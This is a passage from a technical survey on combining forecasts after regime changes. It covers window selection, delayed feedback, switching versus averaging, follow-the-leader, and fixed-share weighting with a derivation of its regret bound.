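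Choosing a discount factor poses the same problem as choosing a window length. Bernaciak and Griffin (2022), in *A loss discounting framework for model averaging and selection*, address it by discounting at more than one level. *Sequential Bayesian Predictive Synthesis* (2023) describes the two-level version, which produces a combined forecast for each of several discount factors. The method then uses a second discount factor to score those forecasts on recent performance, and averages them or selects one. The practitioner still has to choose the second factor carefully. Bernaciak and Griffin report that their method often outperformed more complex ones on macroeconomic forecasts.

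### Choosing the window from the data

Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, propose a method that chooses the window afresh at each step. To compare two forecasters, it works as follows:

1. For every window length, average the difference between the two losses and calculate a margin for noise.
2. Compare each average with those of all shorter windows. If two averages differ by more than their combined margins, count the excess as evidence that the longer window includes outdated losses.
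3. Use the window with the smallest sum of noise margin and excess.

If the losses are bounded and independent, the estimated difference is as accurate, up to a logarithmic factor, as if the date of the last change were known. The method also adapts to slow drift. When the true difference moves by at most Δ per step, the best window length is proportional to Δ^(−2/3), so if the drift is eight times as fast, the best window is a quarter as long.

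The noise margins are wide for a single series. With 100 past steps, one loss per step and 90 per cent confidence, the margin in their theorem exceeds the range of the loss differences for any window of up to 24 steps, so the method could not detect even a large change within such a window. It is better suited to systems that receive many outcomes per step, unless the practitioner gives up the guarantee and uses smaller margins.

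*Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) uses a related rule, which picks the longest window that shows no significant shift when compared with each shorter one.

Another option is to combine several windows instead of choosing one. Liu and Hsieh (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Online Window Size Selection for Portfolio Management*, build one stock portfolio from each candidate window and use the fixed share algorithm to weight the portfolios by their recent losses. They add trading costs to the losses, because changing the weights forces trades even when no individual portfolio changes. A company that pays to revise its gas orders whenever its forecast changes could add that cost in the same way.

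The right window also depends on what the losses are used for. Chen and colleagues use the latest 48 months of errors to choose the settings of each inflation model. In one variant, they use 60 months to adjust how sharply the weights respond to loss, a setting they expect to change gradually. A change in the best forecaster would be slow to show up in windows this long.

### Forecasts of several steps

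The lag is longer for forecasts made further ahead. The loss of a forecast made *H* steps ahead arrives *H* − 1 steps later than that of a one-step forecast, so with a window of *m* steps, the ranking reverses about *H* − 1 + *m*/2 steps after a change, instead of *m*/2. With a 14-step window, the ranking takes about 30 steps to reverse for 24-step forecasts, compared with 7 for one-step forecasts.

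Shortening the window makes up for little of the delay caused by a long forecast horizon. In the example with a change every 100 steps, the 24-step horizon raises the share of wrong picks from 10 to 31 per cent, even when the window is set to its best length, which falls from 13 steps to 9 or 10. If the total lag exceeds half the length of a regime, error-based switching is wrong more often than right. Switching by date avoids this lag.

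Regret is the loss beyond that of the best choice in hindsight. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) shows that delay multiplies regret when outcomes can follow any pattern, but only adds to it when they are random draws from a fixed distribution. The example above falls between these cases, because the delay adds a similar loss at every change.

*Adaptive Hedging under Delayed Feedback* (Korotin, V'yugin and Burnaev, 2019) cites a result that the lowest achievable worst-case regret over *T* steps grows as √(*T*(1 + *D*)) when losses arrive *D* steps late. A delay of 23 steps therefore raises it about fivefold compared with no delay. One way to achieve this rate is to run *D* + 1 separate copies of an ordinary weighting algorithm, each handling every (*D* + 1)th step, but each copy then learns only from the losses on its own steps.

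Korotin and colleagues instead keep a single set of weights and update it with each loss as it arrives. With a delay of *D* steps, the part of their bound that grows with the learning rate (how sharply weights respond to loss) is 1 + 2*D* times as large as without delay. The learning rate that minimizes the bound is therefore smaller by a factor of √(1 + 2*D*), or nearly 7 when *D* is 23. A system with late feedback should respond more gently to each loss, at least to protect against the worst case.

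Chen and colleagues use a version of this method for UK inflation, with separate weights for each horizon. They update the weights for a horizon only when inflation for the target month is known. To allow for what may have changed since, they move 2 per cent of the remaining weight back toward equal shares for each month of the horizon. At 24 months, this spreads 38 per cent of the weight equally among the forecasters.

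#### The cost of late losses in practice

*Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination* measures how much delayed losses increase forecast error. Its system combines a fixed forecaster with corrected versions of the same forecasts. On one exchange-rate series with a 96-step horizon, no loss arrived during the first 96 steps. Throughout that time, the system gave half the weight to a corrected version whose squared error was 65 per cent higher than the fixed forecaster's. That version's weight reached zero between steps 144 and 156, but the system still finished with an error 5.8 per cent higher than the fixed forecaster's.

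Setting the starting weights from earlier data removed this loss, but it backfired with a different base model at a 192-step horizon, where little data remained to train the correction. In four of five runs, the system started with over 96 per cent of the weight on the harmful version, and on average it finished 23 per cent worse than the fixed forecaster.

When forecasters keep learning, a delayed loss may also come from a version of the forecaster that no longer exists. When the researchers added a fast-learning forecaster, the worst result across the series for one base model went from a 0.30 per cent improvement to a 1.22 per cent deterioration. Slowing that forecaster's learning tenfold removed the harm, but the researchers chose the slower rate after seeing the test results.

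#### Waiting for the final figures

Some outcomes are published quickly and then revised. Using the provisional figures shortens the delay but can bias the comparison. If the provisional figures in the earlier derivation are higher than the final ones by *c*, the old forecaster, which is too high by δ, looks better when the average noise exceeds δ/2 − *c*. If *c* is greater than δ/2, a longer window makes the wrong pick more likely.

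The same study tested this on electricity demand in seven European zones, where provisional figures appear within an hour and final ones up to three months later. When the system learned from the provisional figures, its forecasts beat the grid operators' in all seven zones measured against those figures, but in only four measured against the final ones. In Italy, its forecasts were 10.1 per cent better than the operator's on the provisional figures but 6.2 per cent worse on the final ones. Changing the weights could not correct this, because the revision shifts the error of every forecaster, and so of any weighted average, by the same amount.

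Learning from the final figures restored the improvement in all seven zones, even when they arrived 30 days late. The 30-day delay reduced the improvement by at most 2.9 percentage points in four zones and by 6 to 18 points in the other three.

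## Pick one forecaster or average them

Once recent errors are available, the practitioner can use only the forecaster with the lower error or average the two. The better choice depends on how much the forecasters differ in accuracy and how reliably the recent errors show that difference.

### Just after an abrupt shift

Suppose a series jumped to a new level a few steps ago. The old forecaster learned from a long record before the jump, so its forecasts are steady but now too high by δ. The new forecaster learned only from the steps since the jump. Its forecasts are right on average, but with so little data they scatter around the true level with variance *v*. The outcomes contain noise with variance 1 that neither forecaster can predict.

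*Fast Forecasting of Unstable Data Streams for On-Demand Service Platforms* (2023) describes a demand-forecasting system that runs two models after a break. When the system detects the break, it fits a second model to the data since then and keeps running the model fitted to the full record. It must then either use one model's forecast or average the two.

Let *w* be the weight on the new forecaster. The error of the average then has three independent parts: the remaining bias (1 − *w*)δ, the new forecaster's scatter multiplied by *w*, and the noise. Their mean squares add up, so

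expected squared error = 1 + (1 − *w*)²δ² + *w*²*v*.

A larger *w* reduces the bias term and increases the scatter term. The sum is smallest when (1 − *w*)δ² = *wv*, which gives

best weight on the new forecaster = δ²/(δ² + *v*),

with an expected squared error of 1 + δ²*v*/(δ² + *v*). This is lower than the error of either forecaster alone, but the gain is limited. Compared with using only the new forecaster, the best average saves *v*²/(δ² + *v*), which is at most *v*/2 when the new forecaster is the better one.

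Nobody knows δ exactly, so a practical rule has to rely on past errors. A common rule makes each weight inversely proportional to the forecaster's mean squared error (MSE). The old forecaster's MSE is 1 + δ² and the new one's is 1 + *v*, so the new forecaster gets a weight of (1 + δ²)/(2 + δ² + *v*). The table compares the options for *v* = 0.25, the variance of a forecaster that averages the four outcomes since the jump.

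| Bias δ | Old forecaster alone | New forecaster alone | Equal weights | Inverse-MSE weights | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.25 | 1.31 | 1.24 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 5.00 | 1.25 | 2.06 | 1.32 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 10.00 | 1.25 | 3.31 | 1.31 | 1.24 |

With δ = 1, inverse-MSE weights do slightly better than the new forecaster alone. With δ = 3, they do worse, because they give the old forecaster a weight of 11 per cent when the best weight is under 3 per cent. This happens because unpredictable noise adds 1 to both MSEs, which makes the forecasters look more alike than they are. Subtracting the noise variance from both MSEs first would give exactly the best weights, but the practitioner would have to estimate that variance too.

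Setting the two expected errors equal shows where the ranking reverses. Inverse-MSE weights beat the new forecaster alone when

δ² < *v*(3 + *v*)/(1 − *v*).

For *v* = 0.25 the limit is 1.08, so the two perform equally well when the bias is just over one standard deviation of the noise. If *v* is 1 or more, averaging is better regardless of the bias.

The limit falls as the new forecaster gains data. If its forecast is the mean of the *n* outcomes since the jump, *v* is 1/*n* and the limit becomes (3*n* + 1)/(*n*(*n* − 1)), which is 3.5 after two steps, 1.08 after four and 0.34 after ten. When δ = 1, averaging the forecasters is therefore better for the first four steps, and using the new one alone is better from the fifth. Staying with the average too long adds little error if the weights are inverse-MSE. With *v* = 0.25, the average's error is never more than about 0.07 above that of the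 new forecaster alone, however large the bias. With equal weights, the added error keeps growing as the bias grows.

### The cost of choosing from noisy errors

The column for the new forecaster alone assumes that the practitioner knows which forecaster is better. Error-based switching infers this and is sometimes wrong. To isolate the effect of that uncertainty, let *v* = 0, so that the new forecaster is exact apart from noise with standard deviation σ. Any weight on the old forecaster then increases the expected squared error, and the penalty is the amount by which that error exceeds σ².

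Take averaging first, with weights set from the true long-run MSEs. The old forecaster's weight is σ²/(2σ² + δ²). The penalty is the square of this weight times δ²:

penalty = σ⁴δ²/(2σ² + δ²)².

The penalty is small when the old forecaster's bias is small, and also when the bias is large, because the old forecaster then gets little weight. It is largest at δ² = 2σ², where it equals σ²/8.

Switching incurs a penalty of δ² when it picks the old forecaster, which happens with probability Φ(−δ√*m*/(2σ)) for a window of *m* errors, by the wrong-pick formula derived earlier. With one error, the expected penalty peaks at about 0.66σ², when the bias δ is about 2.4σ. With *m* errors, it peaks at about 0.66σ²/*m*, when δ is about 2.4σ/√*m*. The table gives the penalties in units of σ².

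| Bias | Equal weights | Inverse-MSE weights | Switching on 1 error | Switching on 7 errors | Switching on 14 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| σ | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 2σ | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.63 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 3σ | 2.25 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching based on a single error is the worst choice in the table unless the bias is large enough that equal weights do worse. When switching is based on six or more errors, its largest possible penalty is below the σ²/8 penalty of inverse-MSE weights.

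The comparison favors averaging in one respect, because its weights use long-run MSEs, which nobody knows just after a change. If each forecaster's weight is instead inversely proportional to the absolute size of its single past error, numerical integration gives a penalty of about 0.24σ² for δ = σ. This is more than twice the 0.11σ² of the long-run weights, but less than the 0.31σ² of switching on the same error. Most of the advantage of averaging over one-error switching in that row therefore comes from better information about the forecasters.

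The calculation is also biased toward switching, because with *v* = 0 the old forecast contains no useful information. It further assumes that the noise is normal and independent from step to step, that the bias is constant, and that the window contains no errors from before the change.

### When the last winner always loses

Switching can fail even without noise. Suppose the outcomes alternate between 0 and 1, forecaster A always predicts 0, and forecaster B always predicts 1. A rule that picks the forecaster with the smaller last error picks A after an outcome of 0, but the next outcome is 1. The rule then picks B, but the next outcome is 0, so it is wrong every time.

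Switching has a squared error of 1 at every step, while using only A or only B gives an average squared error of 0.5. The equal-weight average of the two forecasts is always 0.5 and has a squared error of 0.25.

Averaging does not improve on switching if its weights depend only on the last error. Inverse-error weighting gives all the weight to a forecaster whose last error was zero, so the forecast is the same as under switching. Svoboda and colleagues' formula gives the same result.

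A longer window helps averaging but may not help switching. In any window with an odd number of steps, the forecaster that was right last time has been right one more time than the other, so switching still picks it and is still wrong every time. With a seven-step window, the inverse-MSE weights are 4/7 and 3/7, which gives averaging a squared error of 0.33. This error approaches 0.25 as the window grows.

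A practitioner would soon notice a series this regular, but the same failure can occur whenever regimes last about as long as the rule takes to react, because the rule then switches forecasters just as the regime changes again.

#### Follow-the-leader

In online learning, error-based switching with a window that covers the whole record is called follow-the-leader. At each step it uses the forecaster with the smallest total loss so far, splitting the weight equally in a tie. De Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013) show in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* that if every loss lies between 0 and 1, the method's regret against the best single forecaster is at most the number of times the lead changes.

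Follow-the-leader's regret is the gap between its total loss and the leader's. While one forecaster stays in the lead, both totals grow by the same amount at each step, so the regret stays the same. A step on which the lead changes adds at most 1 to the regret. If one forecaster has a lower average loss than the others and the losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the lead changes only a finite number of times, so the regret eventually stops growing.

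Following the current leader can do very well or very badly on sequences of losses that look almost identical. In one experiment, two forecasters had losses of ½ and 0 on the first step, then took turns losing 1, with the other losing 0. The initial ½ breaks every tie in favor of the forecaster that loses next, so the leader always takes the next loss, and the regret reaches about 500 after 1,000 steps. In a second experiment, the same forecaster lost on the first two steps before the alternation began. The other forecaster stayed in the lead throughout, and the regret was only ½.

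Any other fixed rule for picking a forecaster has the same weakness. If A always predicts 0, B always predicts 1, and each outcome is the opposite of the rule's pick, the rule loses 1 at every step. The losses of A and B add up to 1 per step, so the better of them loses at most half as much overall.

Averaging avoids this because it can put the forecast between 0 and 1. The best-studied scheme, exponential weighting, gives each forecaster a weight proportional to *e* raised to the power of −η times its total loss, where η is the learning rate. As η goes to infinity, the scheme becomes follow-the-leader. With the best η for a known number of steps *T*, the regret against the best of *K* forecasters is at most √(*T* ln *K*/2). For two forecasters and 1,000 steps, that is about 19, compared with 500 for follow-the-leader in the bad case.

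This protection increases regret on easy data. In the second experiment, AdaHedge, the researchers' own averaging algorithm, had regret close to its worst-case bound, while follow-the-leader had almost none. AdaHedge lowers its learning rate after losses, which spreads the weights more evenly and can lead to further losses.

FlipFlop therefore alternates between follow-the-leader and AdaHedge. It starts with follow-the-leader and keeps a running total of the excess loss from each mode. When the current mode's total becomes too large relative to the other's, it switches. Its regret is at most 5.64 times follow-the-leader's regret, plus 4.64, and is also within a constant factor of AdaHedge's worst-case bound.

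All these guarantees compare the rule with the best single forecaster over the whole record, so they give little protection against a regime change. If the old forecaster leads by 100 units of loss when the regime changes and the new one gains 0.5 per step afterward, follow-the-leader takes 200 steps to switch. The guarantee for fixed share does allow for regime changes.

#### Why squared loss favours averaging

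For squared error, the advantage of averaging has an exact form. With any weights that sum to one,

squared error of the average = weighted average of the squared errors − weighted variance of the forecasts.

In the alternating example with equal weights, the forecasters' average squared error is 0.5. Subtracting the variance of their forecasts, 0 and 1, which is 0.25, leaves a squared error of 0.25 for the averaged forecast. The more the forecasters disagree, the larger this reduction, whichever of them is right. Switching uses one forecast at a time, so it gets no such reduction. Averaging can still be worse than picking a good forecaster, because giving weight to a poor one raises the average squared error.

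Averaging brings no such reduction in absolute error when the outcome equals one of the forecasts. In the alternating example, equal weights give an absolute error of 0.5, which is also the average for A or B alone.

The guarantees also differ between squared and absolute error. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006) show in *Prediction, Learning, and Games* that when forecasts and outcomes lie between 0 and 1, exponential weighting with η = ½ has a total squared error at most 2 ln *N* above that of the best of *N* forecasters, however long the series. For two forecasters, this limit is about 1.4. Their proof needs *e* to the power of −η × loss to be a concave function of the forecast (one that curves downwards). This holds for squared error as long as no squared error exceeds 1/(2η). It never holds for absolute error, for which no rule can keep its excess over the best forecaster below a fixed limit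 as the series grows.

On the alternating series, exponential weighting with η = ½ has an average squared error of 0.32. This is well below the 0.5 of either forecaster alone, but above the 0.25 of equal weighting.

### Picking with other signals

The rules so far assume that the forecaster with the lower recent error will also do better next. A different approach, which Granziera and Sekhposyan also took, is to predict which forecaster will do better from any information available at the time. Zhu and Timmermann (2021), in *Conditional Rotation Between Forecasting Models*, study a rule of this type, which they call dynamic rotation. Over a window of past steps, it fits the regression

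(loss of forecaster 1 − loss of forecaster 2) at step *t* + 1 = θ₀ + θ₁ × (signal at step *t*) + error.

The rule then puts the latest signal into the fitted equation. If the predicted difference is zero or negative, it uses forecaster 1; otherwise, it uses forecaster 2.

Without the signal, θ₀ is the average loss difference over the window, so dynamic rotation reduces to error-based switching. With a signal, it can also fit other patterns. On the alternating series, the loss difference changes sign at every step. If the signal is the last loss difference, the regression gives θ₀ = 0 and θ₁ = −1, and the rule picks the right forecaster every time.

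The idea builds on a test that Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White published in 2006. The Diebold–Mariano test compares average losses, while the Giacomini–White test checks whether anything known beforehand predicts which forecaster will have the smaller loss. It multiplies each loss difference by the earlier signal and checks whether the products average to zero. On the alternating series, the average loss difference is zero, so the Diebold–Mariano test detects no difference between the forecasters. With the last loss difference as the signal, every product is −1, so the average is not zero.

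#### When rotation can work

Zhu and Timmermann derive conditions under which rotating between two models, each of which omits the other's predictor, has a lower expected squared error than using either model alone. Neither model can be too dominant, because the rule switches models only when the predicted loss difference changes sign. At least one model must contain a reasonably strong predictor. The signal must also be correlated with the product of a model's predictor and the noise in the outcome, which means it must indicate when the noise will tend to push the outcome in the direction that the predictor points.

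A signal can satisfy the last condition without helping to predict the outcome by itself. A modeller who has the predictors could use the same information by adding the product of predictor and signal to the forecasting model, but someone using forecasts from a survey or another organisation does not see the predictors. In simulations where the predictors were available, the enlarged model's squared error was 5 to 10 per cent lower than that of rotation when the signal was very strong. Rotation did slightly better with weak signals because it avoided the error of estimating extra coefficients.

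The theory also shows that any fixed average of the two models has a higher expected error than the stronger model alone. But this result assumes that one predictor's coefficient shrinks faster than the other's as the sample grows, so that one model eventually becomes far better. The theory excludes the case where both coefficients equal β and the predictors are independent with variance 1. In that case, each model alone adds β² to the unavoidable error, while the equal-weight average adds only β²/2.

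The simulations used 100 steps to fit the models, 100 to fit the rotation rule and 200 to test it. Compared with averaging by inverse MSE, rotation reduced the squared error by up to 21 per cent and was never more than 0.7 per cent worse. The largest gains came with a strong signal and a fairly strong predictor. When both were weak, rotation and averaging were almost equally accurate. With a useless signal and one clearly better model, rotation was 1 to 2 per cent worse than always using that model. Halving the window for fitting the rotation rule made rotation somewhat less accurate.

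In *Gains from Switching Between Forecasts*, Timmermann and Zhu (2022) derive further bounds on the expected gain, including for a predictor that changes very slowly.

#### Inflation and stock returns

Zhu and Timmermann also tested rotation on real forecasts of quarterly US inflation from 1968 to 2014, using the Greenbook (the Federal Reserve staff's internal forecasts) and the average of the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The rule used a ten-year window. They tried three signals, and the average loss difference over the last four quarters worked best. The others were the unemployment gap and the difference between the squared forecasts.

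The table shows how much rotation with the best signal changed the mean squared error. Negative numbers mean the error fell. The results depend on whether revised or early inflation figures count as the outcome. The revised figures are those published by December 2020, and the early figures are those available two quarters after the quarter in question.

| Quarters ahead | Against the Fed, revised figures | Against the survey, revised figures | Against the Fed, early figures | Against the survey, early figures |
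|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −13% | −17% | +4% | −23% |
| 2 | −20% | −36% | +1% | −20% |
| 3 | −17% | −27% | −7% | −28% |
| 4 | −19% | −23% | −7% | −24% |

On the revised figures, rotation beat both sources at every horizon. But no forecaster in the 1980s or 1990s could have computed losses from figures published by 2020. The early figures are closer to what a real-time rule could use, and on those, rotation's gain over the Federal Reserve's forecasts shrinks to 7 per cent at the two longer horizons and disappears at the shorter ones. The large gains over the survey are weaker evidence for rotation, because always using the Federal Reserve's forecasts would have achieved most of them. On the early figures, those forecasts already had a 19 to 26 per cent lower squared error than the survey's.

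The best signal was also a measure of recent error. Compared with ordinary switching, rotation added a decade of data on how well a recent lead predicts the next one.

For quarterly returns on the S&P 500 share index from 1967 to 2019, the results were weaker. The simple forecaster, the average past return (the "prevailing mean"), beat 16 of 17 models that each used one predictor. Rotating between the prevailing mean and a model, with the unemployment gap as the signal, beat the prevailing mean for only three of the 17 predictors. It beat the model itself for ten, by up to 23 per cent, and was never more than 1 per cent worse than the model. But an equal-weight average of the 17 models beat the prevailing mean by 2.3 per cent, and rotating between that average and the prevailing mean did about as well as the average alone.

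#### Picking first and then averaging

*Predicting bond return predictability* (2020) combines picking and averaging. It uses monthly returns on US Treasury bonds from 1962 to 2018 and extends the Giacomini–White test to many forecasters. At each step, the rule predicts every forecaster's relative loss from the state of the economy, drops those predicted to do worse, and averages the rest with equal weights. The number of forecasters kept varies from one to all of them.

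This rule beat an equal-weight average of all the forecasters. It also beat a version that selected forecasters by past average performance, which did no better than the equal-weight average. The standard bond-return models did well when economic activity was high and uncertainty was low, but in other periods they mostly did worse than a benchmark that predicts no change in the expected return. Economic conditions identified those periods better than the forecasters' past errors did.

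### Why equal weights are hard to beat

The economists James Stock and Mark Watson coined the term "forecast combination puzzle" for the repeated finding that simple averages do better than sophisticated weighting schemes. Pinar, Stengos and Yazgan (2012), in *Is there an optimal forecast combination*, list studies from 1989 to 2010 in which equal weights often beat estimated "optimal" ones. Optimal weights minimise the expected squared error, so equal weights could at best match them if the true error variances and correlations were known. In practice, forecasters have to estimate those variances and correlations, so the resulting weights can do worse than equal ones.

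Suppose forecasters A and B have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero, and B's standard deviation is 20 per cent larger than A's. If A's error variance is 1, B's is 1.44. Averaging them with equal weights gives an error variance of (1 + 1.44)/4 = 0.61, and the best weights, 0.59 on A and 0.41 on B, give 0.590. Knowing the best weights exactly would therefore reduce the error variance by only 3 per cent.

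When the weights are estimated from the last *m* errors of each forecaster, estimation error adds about 0.57/*m* to the variance, so estimated weights beat equal weights only when *m* is around 30 or more. With monthly data, that takes two and a half years without a regime change. If B's standard deviation is 50 per cent larger than A's, about six errors are enough. If the forecasters are equally accurate, estimated weights are always worse.

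Forecasters that use similar data tend to make the same mistakes, so optimal weights also depend on the correlation between their errors. Zhu and Timmermann note that high correlations can produce large and unstable weights. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026), which compares equal and optimal weights for forecasting share returns, allows negative weights so that one forecast can offset the bias of another, but this also allows larger estimation errors.

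Inverse-MSE weights are a compromise because they ignore the correlations between the forecasters' errors. Shared noise keeps the weights too close to equal just after a large shift, but nearly equal weights are about right when two forecasters are similar.

Pinar and colleagues report two explanations from the literature. One is the estimation error just described, and the other is instability, which makes weights fitted to the past wrong for the future. Gerda Claeskens and colleagues (2016) give a theoretical account of the first. *Fast Forecasting of Unstable Data Streams for On-Demand Service Platforms* cites that account as a reason for averaging its full-record and post-break models with equal weights after a break.

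The puzzle has exceptions. Pinar and colleagues looked for the best and worst fixed weights for combining seven models of weekly exchange rates, tested on 2007 to 2010. The simple average was neither the best nor the worst combination. The best combinations gave more than equal weight to a neural network and to a model whose equation changes when the series crosses a threshold. The worst gave much more weight to the random walk, which repeats the last value. Because the researchers chose these weights using the test errors, the results show that better weights existed, but not whether anyone could have found them in advance.

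Equal weights can also do worse than estimated weights when the regime changes. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) simulated a series whose dynamics changed abruptly and combined six models that used between one and six past values. The simple average was less robust than two schemes that set their weights from a rolling window of errors, one of them based on Bates and Granger's method. The researchers had not tuned the window.

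Liu and Vasnev start from the plain average and correct it using its own past errors, which requires estimating far less than correcting every forecaster separately. This suits the period after a shift, when an equal-weight average of the old and new forecasters is persistently off by δ/2. *The Simulacrum* (2026) trains a neural network on artificial series that mix two standard types of model in known proportions. Because the proportions are known, the network can learn the right weights, but its advantage on a real series depends on how closely that series resembles the artificial ones.

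After a suspected regime change, whether to pick one forecaster or average the two depends mostly on how much their errors differ. Equal weights are a good default while the errors are similar, because a few recent errors don't reliably show which forecaster is better. Once the old forecaster is biased by two or three standard deviations of the noise, equal weights add one to two times the noise variance to the squared error at every step, and about seven recent errors are enough to identify the better forecaster almost every time.

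## Keep a dropped forecaster available: exponential weights and fixed share

A forecaster that has done badly for months may become the best again, as a winter model does when the heating season returns. A rolling error window allows for this by dropping old losses. Exponential weighting uses the whole record, so it can take a very long time to restore a forecaster whose weight has fallen close to zero. Fixed share removes most of this delay by adding one line to the update.

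### Why exponential weights recover slowly

At each step, exponential weighting multiplies every forecaster's weight by *e*^(−η × its loss), then divides all the weights by their sum. The ratio of two weights therefore depends only on the difference between the two forecasters' total losses.

Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and B's loss exceeds A's by the same gap at every step, with η × gap = 0.1. After 100 steps the ratio of B's weight to A's is *e*⁻¹⁰, so B holds about 0.00005 of the total. Then the regime changes and the gap reverses. The exponent now rises by 0.1 per step, so B needs another 100 steps to regain half the weight. If B had trailed for 1,000 steps, it would need 1,000 steps to recover.

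A higher learning rate doesn't shorten the wait. Doubling η doubles the speed of B's recovery, but it also doubles the deficit, and the weights become equal only when the total losses do. In a simple program, B's weight can also round to zero, after which no multiplication can bring it back. This happens after about 7,450 steps of this kind, or ten months of hourly data, because standard computer arithmetic cannot represent a positive number much below *e*⁻⁷⁴⁵.

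### The fixed-share update

Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, write the rule in a form that is easy to program. With *N* forecasters, each step goes as follows:

1. Forecast with the current weights: add up each forecast times its weight *w*.
2. When the outcome arrives, multiply each weight by *e*^(−η × loss) and divide by the sum. Call the results *v*. This is the exponential-weights update.
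3. Set each new weight to (1 − α) × *v* + α/*N*.

The third line takes a fraction α of all the weight and divides it equally among the forecasters, so no forecaster's weight can fall below α/*N*, however badly it does.

In the same example with α = 0.01, B loses about a tenth of its weight at each step while it trails, and gains 0.005 from sharing. Its weight settles at about 0.05, a thousand times its weight under exponential weights. At the first step after the change, the loss update raises B's weight from 0.050 to 0.055, and sharing raises it to 0.99 × 0.055 + 0.005 = 0.059. B's weight passes one half after 24 steps, compared with 100 under exponential weights. The table shows the same calculation for other sharing rates.

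| Sharing rate α | B's weight just before the change | Steps for B to regain half the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (exponential weights) | 0.00005 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 46 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 24 |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 6 |

Fixed share recovers faster after a change than exponential weights, but it is less accurate while the regime is stable. In the 100 steps before the change, the worse forecaster held an average of 11 per cent of the weight under fixed share with α = 0.01, compared with 7 per cent under exponential weights. In the 100 steps after it, the forecaster that was now worse held an average of 28 per cent under fixed share and 93 per cent under exponential weights. With α = 0.1, the worse forecaster keeps 31 per cent of the weight for as long as the regime lasts, which is hardly better than equal weighting if the forecasters differ a lot.

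Some versions of the rule, such as the one in Lu and Zhang's *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (2019), pass the shared weight only to the other forecasters, α/(*N* − 1) to each. This is the same rule with a rescaled rate. With two forecasters, sharing 0.01 between both is the same as passing 0.005 to the other one. The regret bound is simpler in this form, so *a* below is the fraction of its weight that each forecaster passes to the others.

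### Deriving the regret bound

Shifting regret is the rule's total loss minus that of the best sequence of forecasters with a given number of switches, *S*. Like the earlier guarantee for squared error, the bound requires *e*^(−η × loss) to be a concave function of the forecast. Assos, Brahmbhatt and Hazan (2026), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts in Online Convex Optimization*, call such losses exp-concave.

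A concave function of an average is at least the average of the function's values, so at every step

*e*^(−η × loss of the averaged forecast) ≥ the weighted average of *e*^(−η × loss) over the forecasters.

Now treat every possible sequence of forecasters as a forecaster in its own right. Over *T* steps there are *N*^*T* of them. Each one gets a starting weight, or prior, equal to the chance of producing it by the following random process. Pick the first forecaster at random. At each later step, keep the same forecaster with probability 1 − *a*, or move to one of the others with probability *a*/(*N* − 1) each. A sequence with *S* switches then has the prior

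(1/*N*) × (1 − *a*)^(*T* − 1 − *S*) × (*a*/(*N* − 1))^*S*.

Bousquet's *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-Line Shifting Algorithms* shows that running exponential weights on all these sequences gives exactly the fixed-share weights. Forecaster *i*'s fixed-share weight is the total weight of the sequences that use *i* at the current step. A loss multiplies all these sequences' weights by the same factor, which is the loss update. Extending the sequences by a step leaves 1 − *a* of the total with *i* and moves *a*/(*N* − 1) of it to each of the other forecasters, which is the share update. A program can therefore track just the *N* totals instead of a weight for every sequence.

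The right-hand side of the inequality is the factor by which the total weight of all sequences shrinks at that step. Multiplying over the whole record gives

*e*^(−η × total loss of the rule) ≥ the sum over all sequences of prior × *e*^(−η × total loss of the sequence).

A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them. Keeping only the best sequence and taking logarithms gives

total loss of the rule ≤ total loss of the best sequence + (1/η) × ln(1/its prior).

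The last term is smallest when *a* = *S*/(*T* − 1), the frequency with which the best sequence switches. The bound on the shifting regret is then

(1/η) × [ln *N* + *S* ln(*N* − 1) + (*T* − 1) × *H*(*S*/(*T* − 1))],

where *H*(*x*) = −*x* ln *x* − (1 − *x*) ln(1 − *x*) is the entropy in nats, meaning with natural logarithms. As in Herbster and Warmuth's bound, one part (the terms containing *N*) reflects the search for the best forecaster and the other (the entropy term) the unknown dates of the switches.

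With two forecasters and a year of daily data, the bound is 22.7/η for 4 switches and 56.8/η for 13. Nearly all of each bound comes from the dates of the switches, because with two forecasters each switch can only be to the other one.

### What the bound is worth

The guarantee holds for any series of outcomes. It doesn't require the errors to be independent, the regimes to last any particular length of time, or the practitioner to know when the regimes change.

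If *M* is the largest miss by any forecaster, squared error is exp-concave at η = 1/(2*M*²), and the bound of 22.7/η becomes 45.4*M*². The rule could therefore fall behind the best four-switch sequence by the equivalent of 45 misses of size *M* in a year, or 114 with 13 switches.

The bound guarantees an improvement on the best single forecaster only if the tracking gain exceeds the bound divided by the number of steps, which is 0.124*M*² per day for four switches. If the errors are roughly normal and the largest is three standard deviations, a forecaster's mean squared error is only *M*²/9, or 0.11*M*². The bound then could not guarantee an improvement even if the best sequence made no errors.

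More frequent outcomes greatly reduce the bound per step, because the total bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. If the same year has 8,760 hourly steps and each loss arrives before the next forecast, the bound for four switches is 70.9*M*², or 0.008*M*² per step.

The actual regret is often lower than the bound. In the recovery example, the bound for one switch in 200 steps is 7.0/η, but the rule's regret is at most about 4/η. Regret can be negative, because an average of forecasts can beat every sequence that uses one forecaster at a time. Neither the bound nor the regret shows whether the forecasters are good or whether fixed share will beat an equal-weight average.

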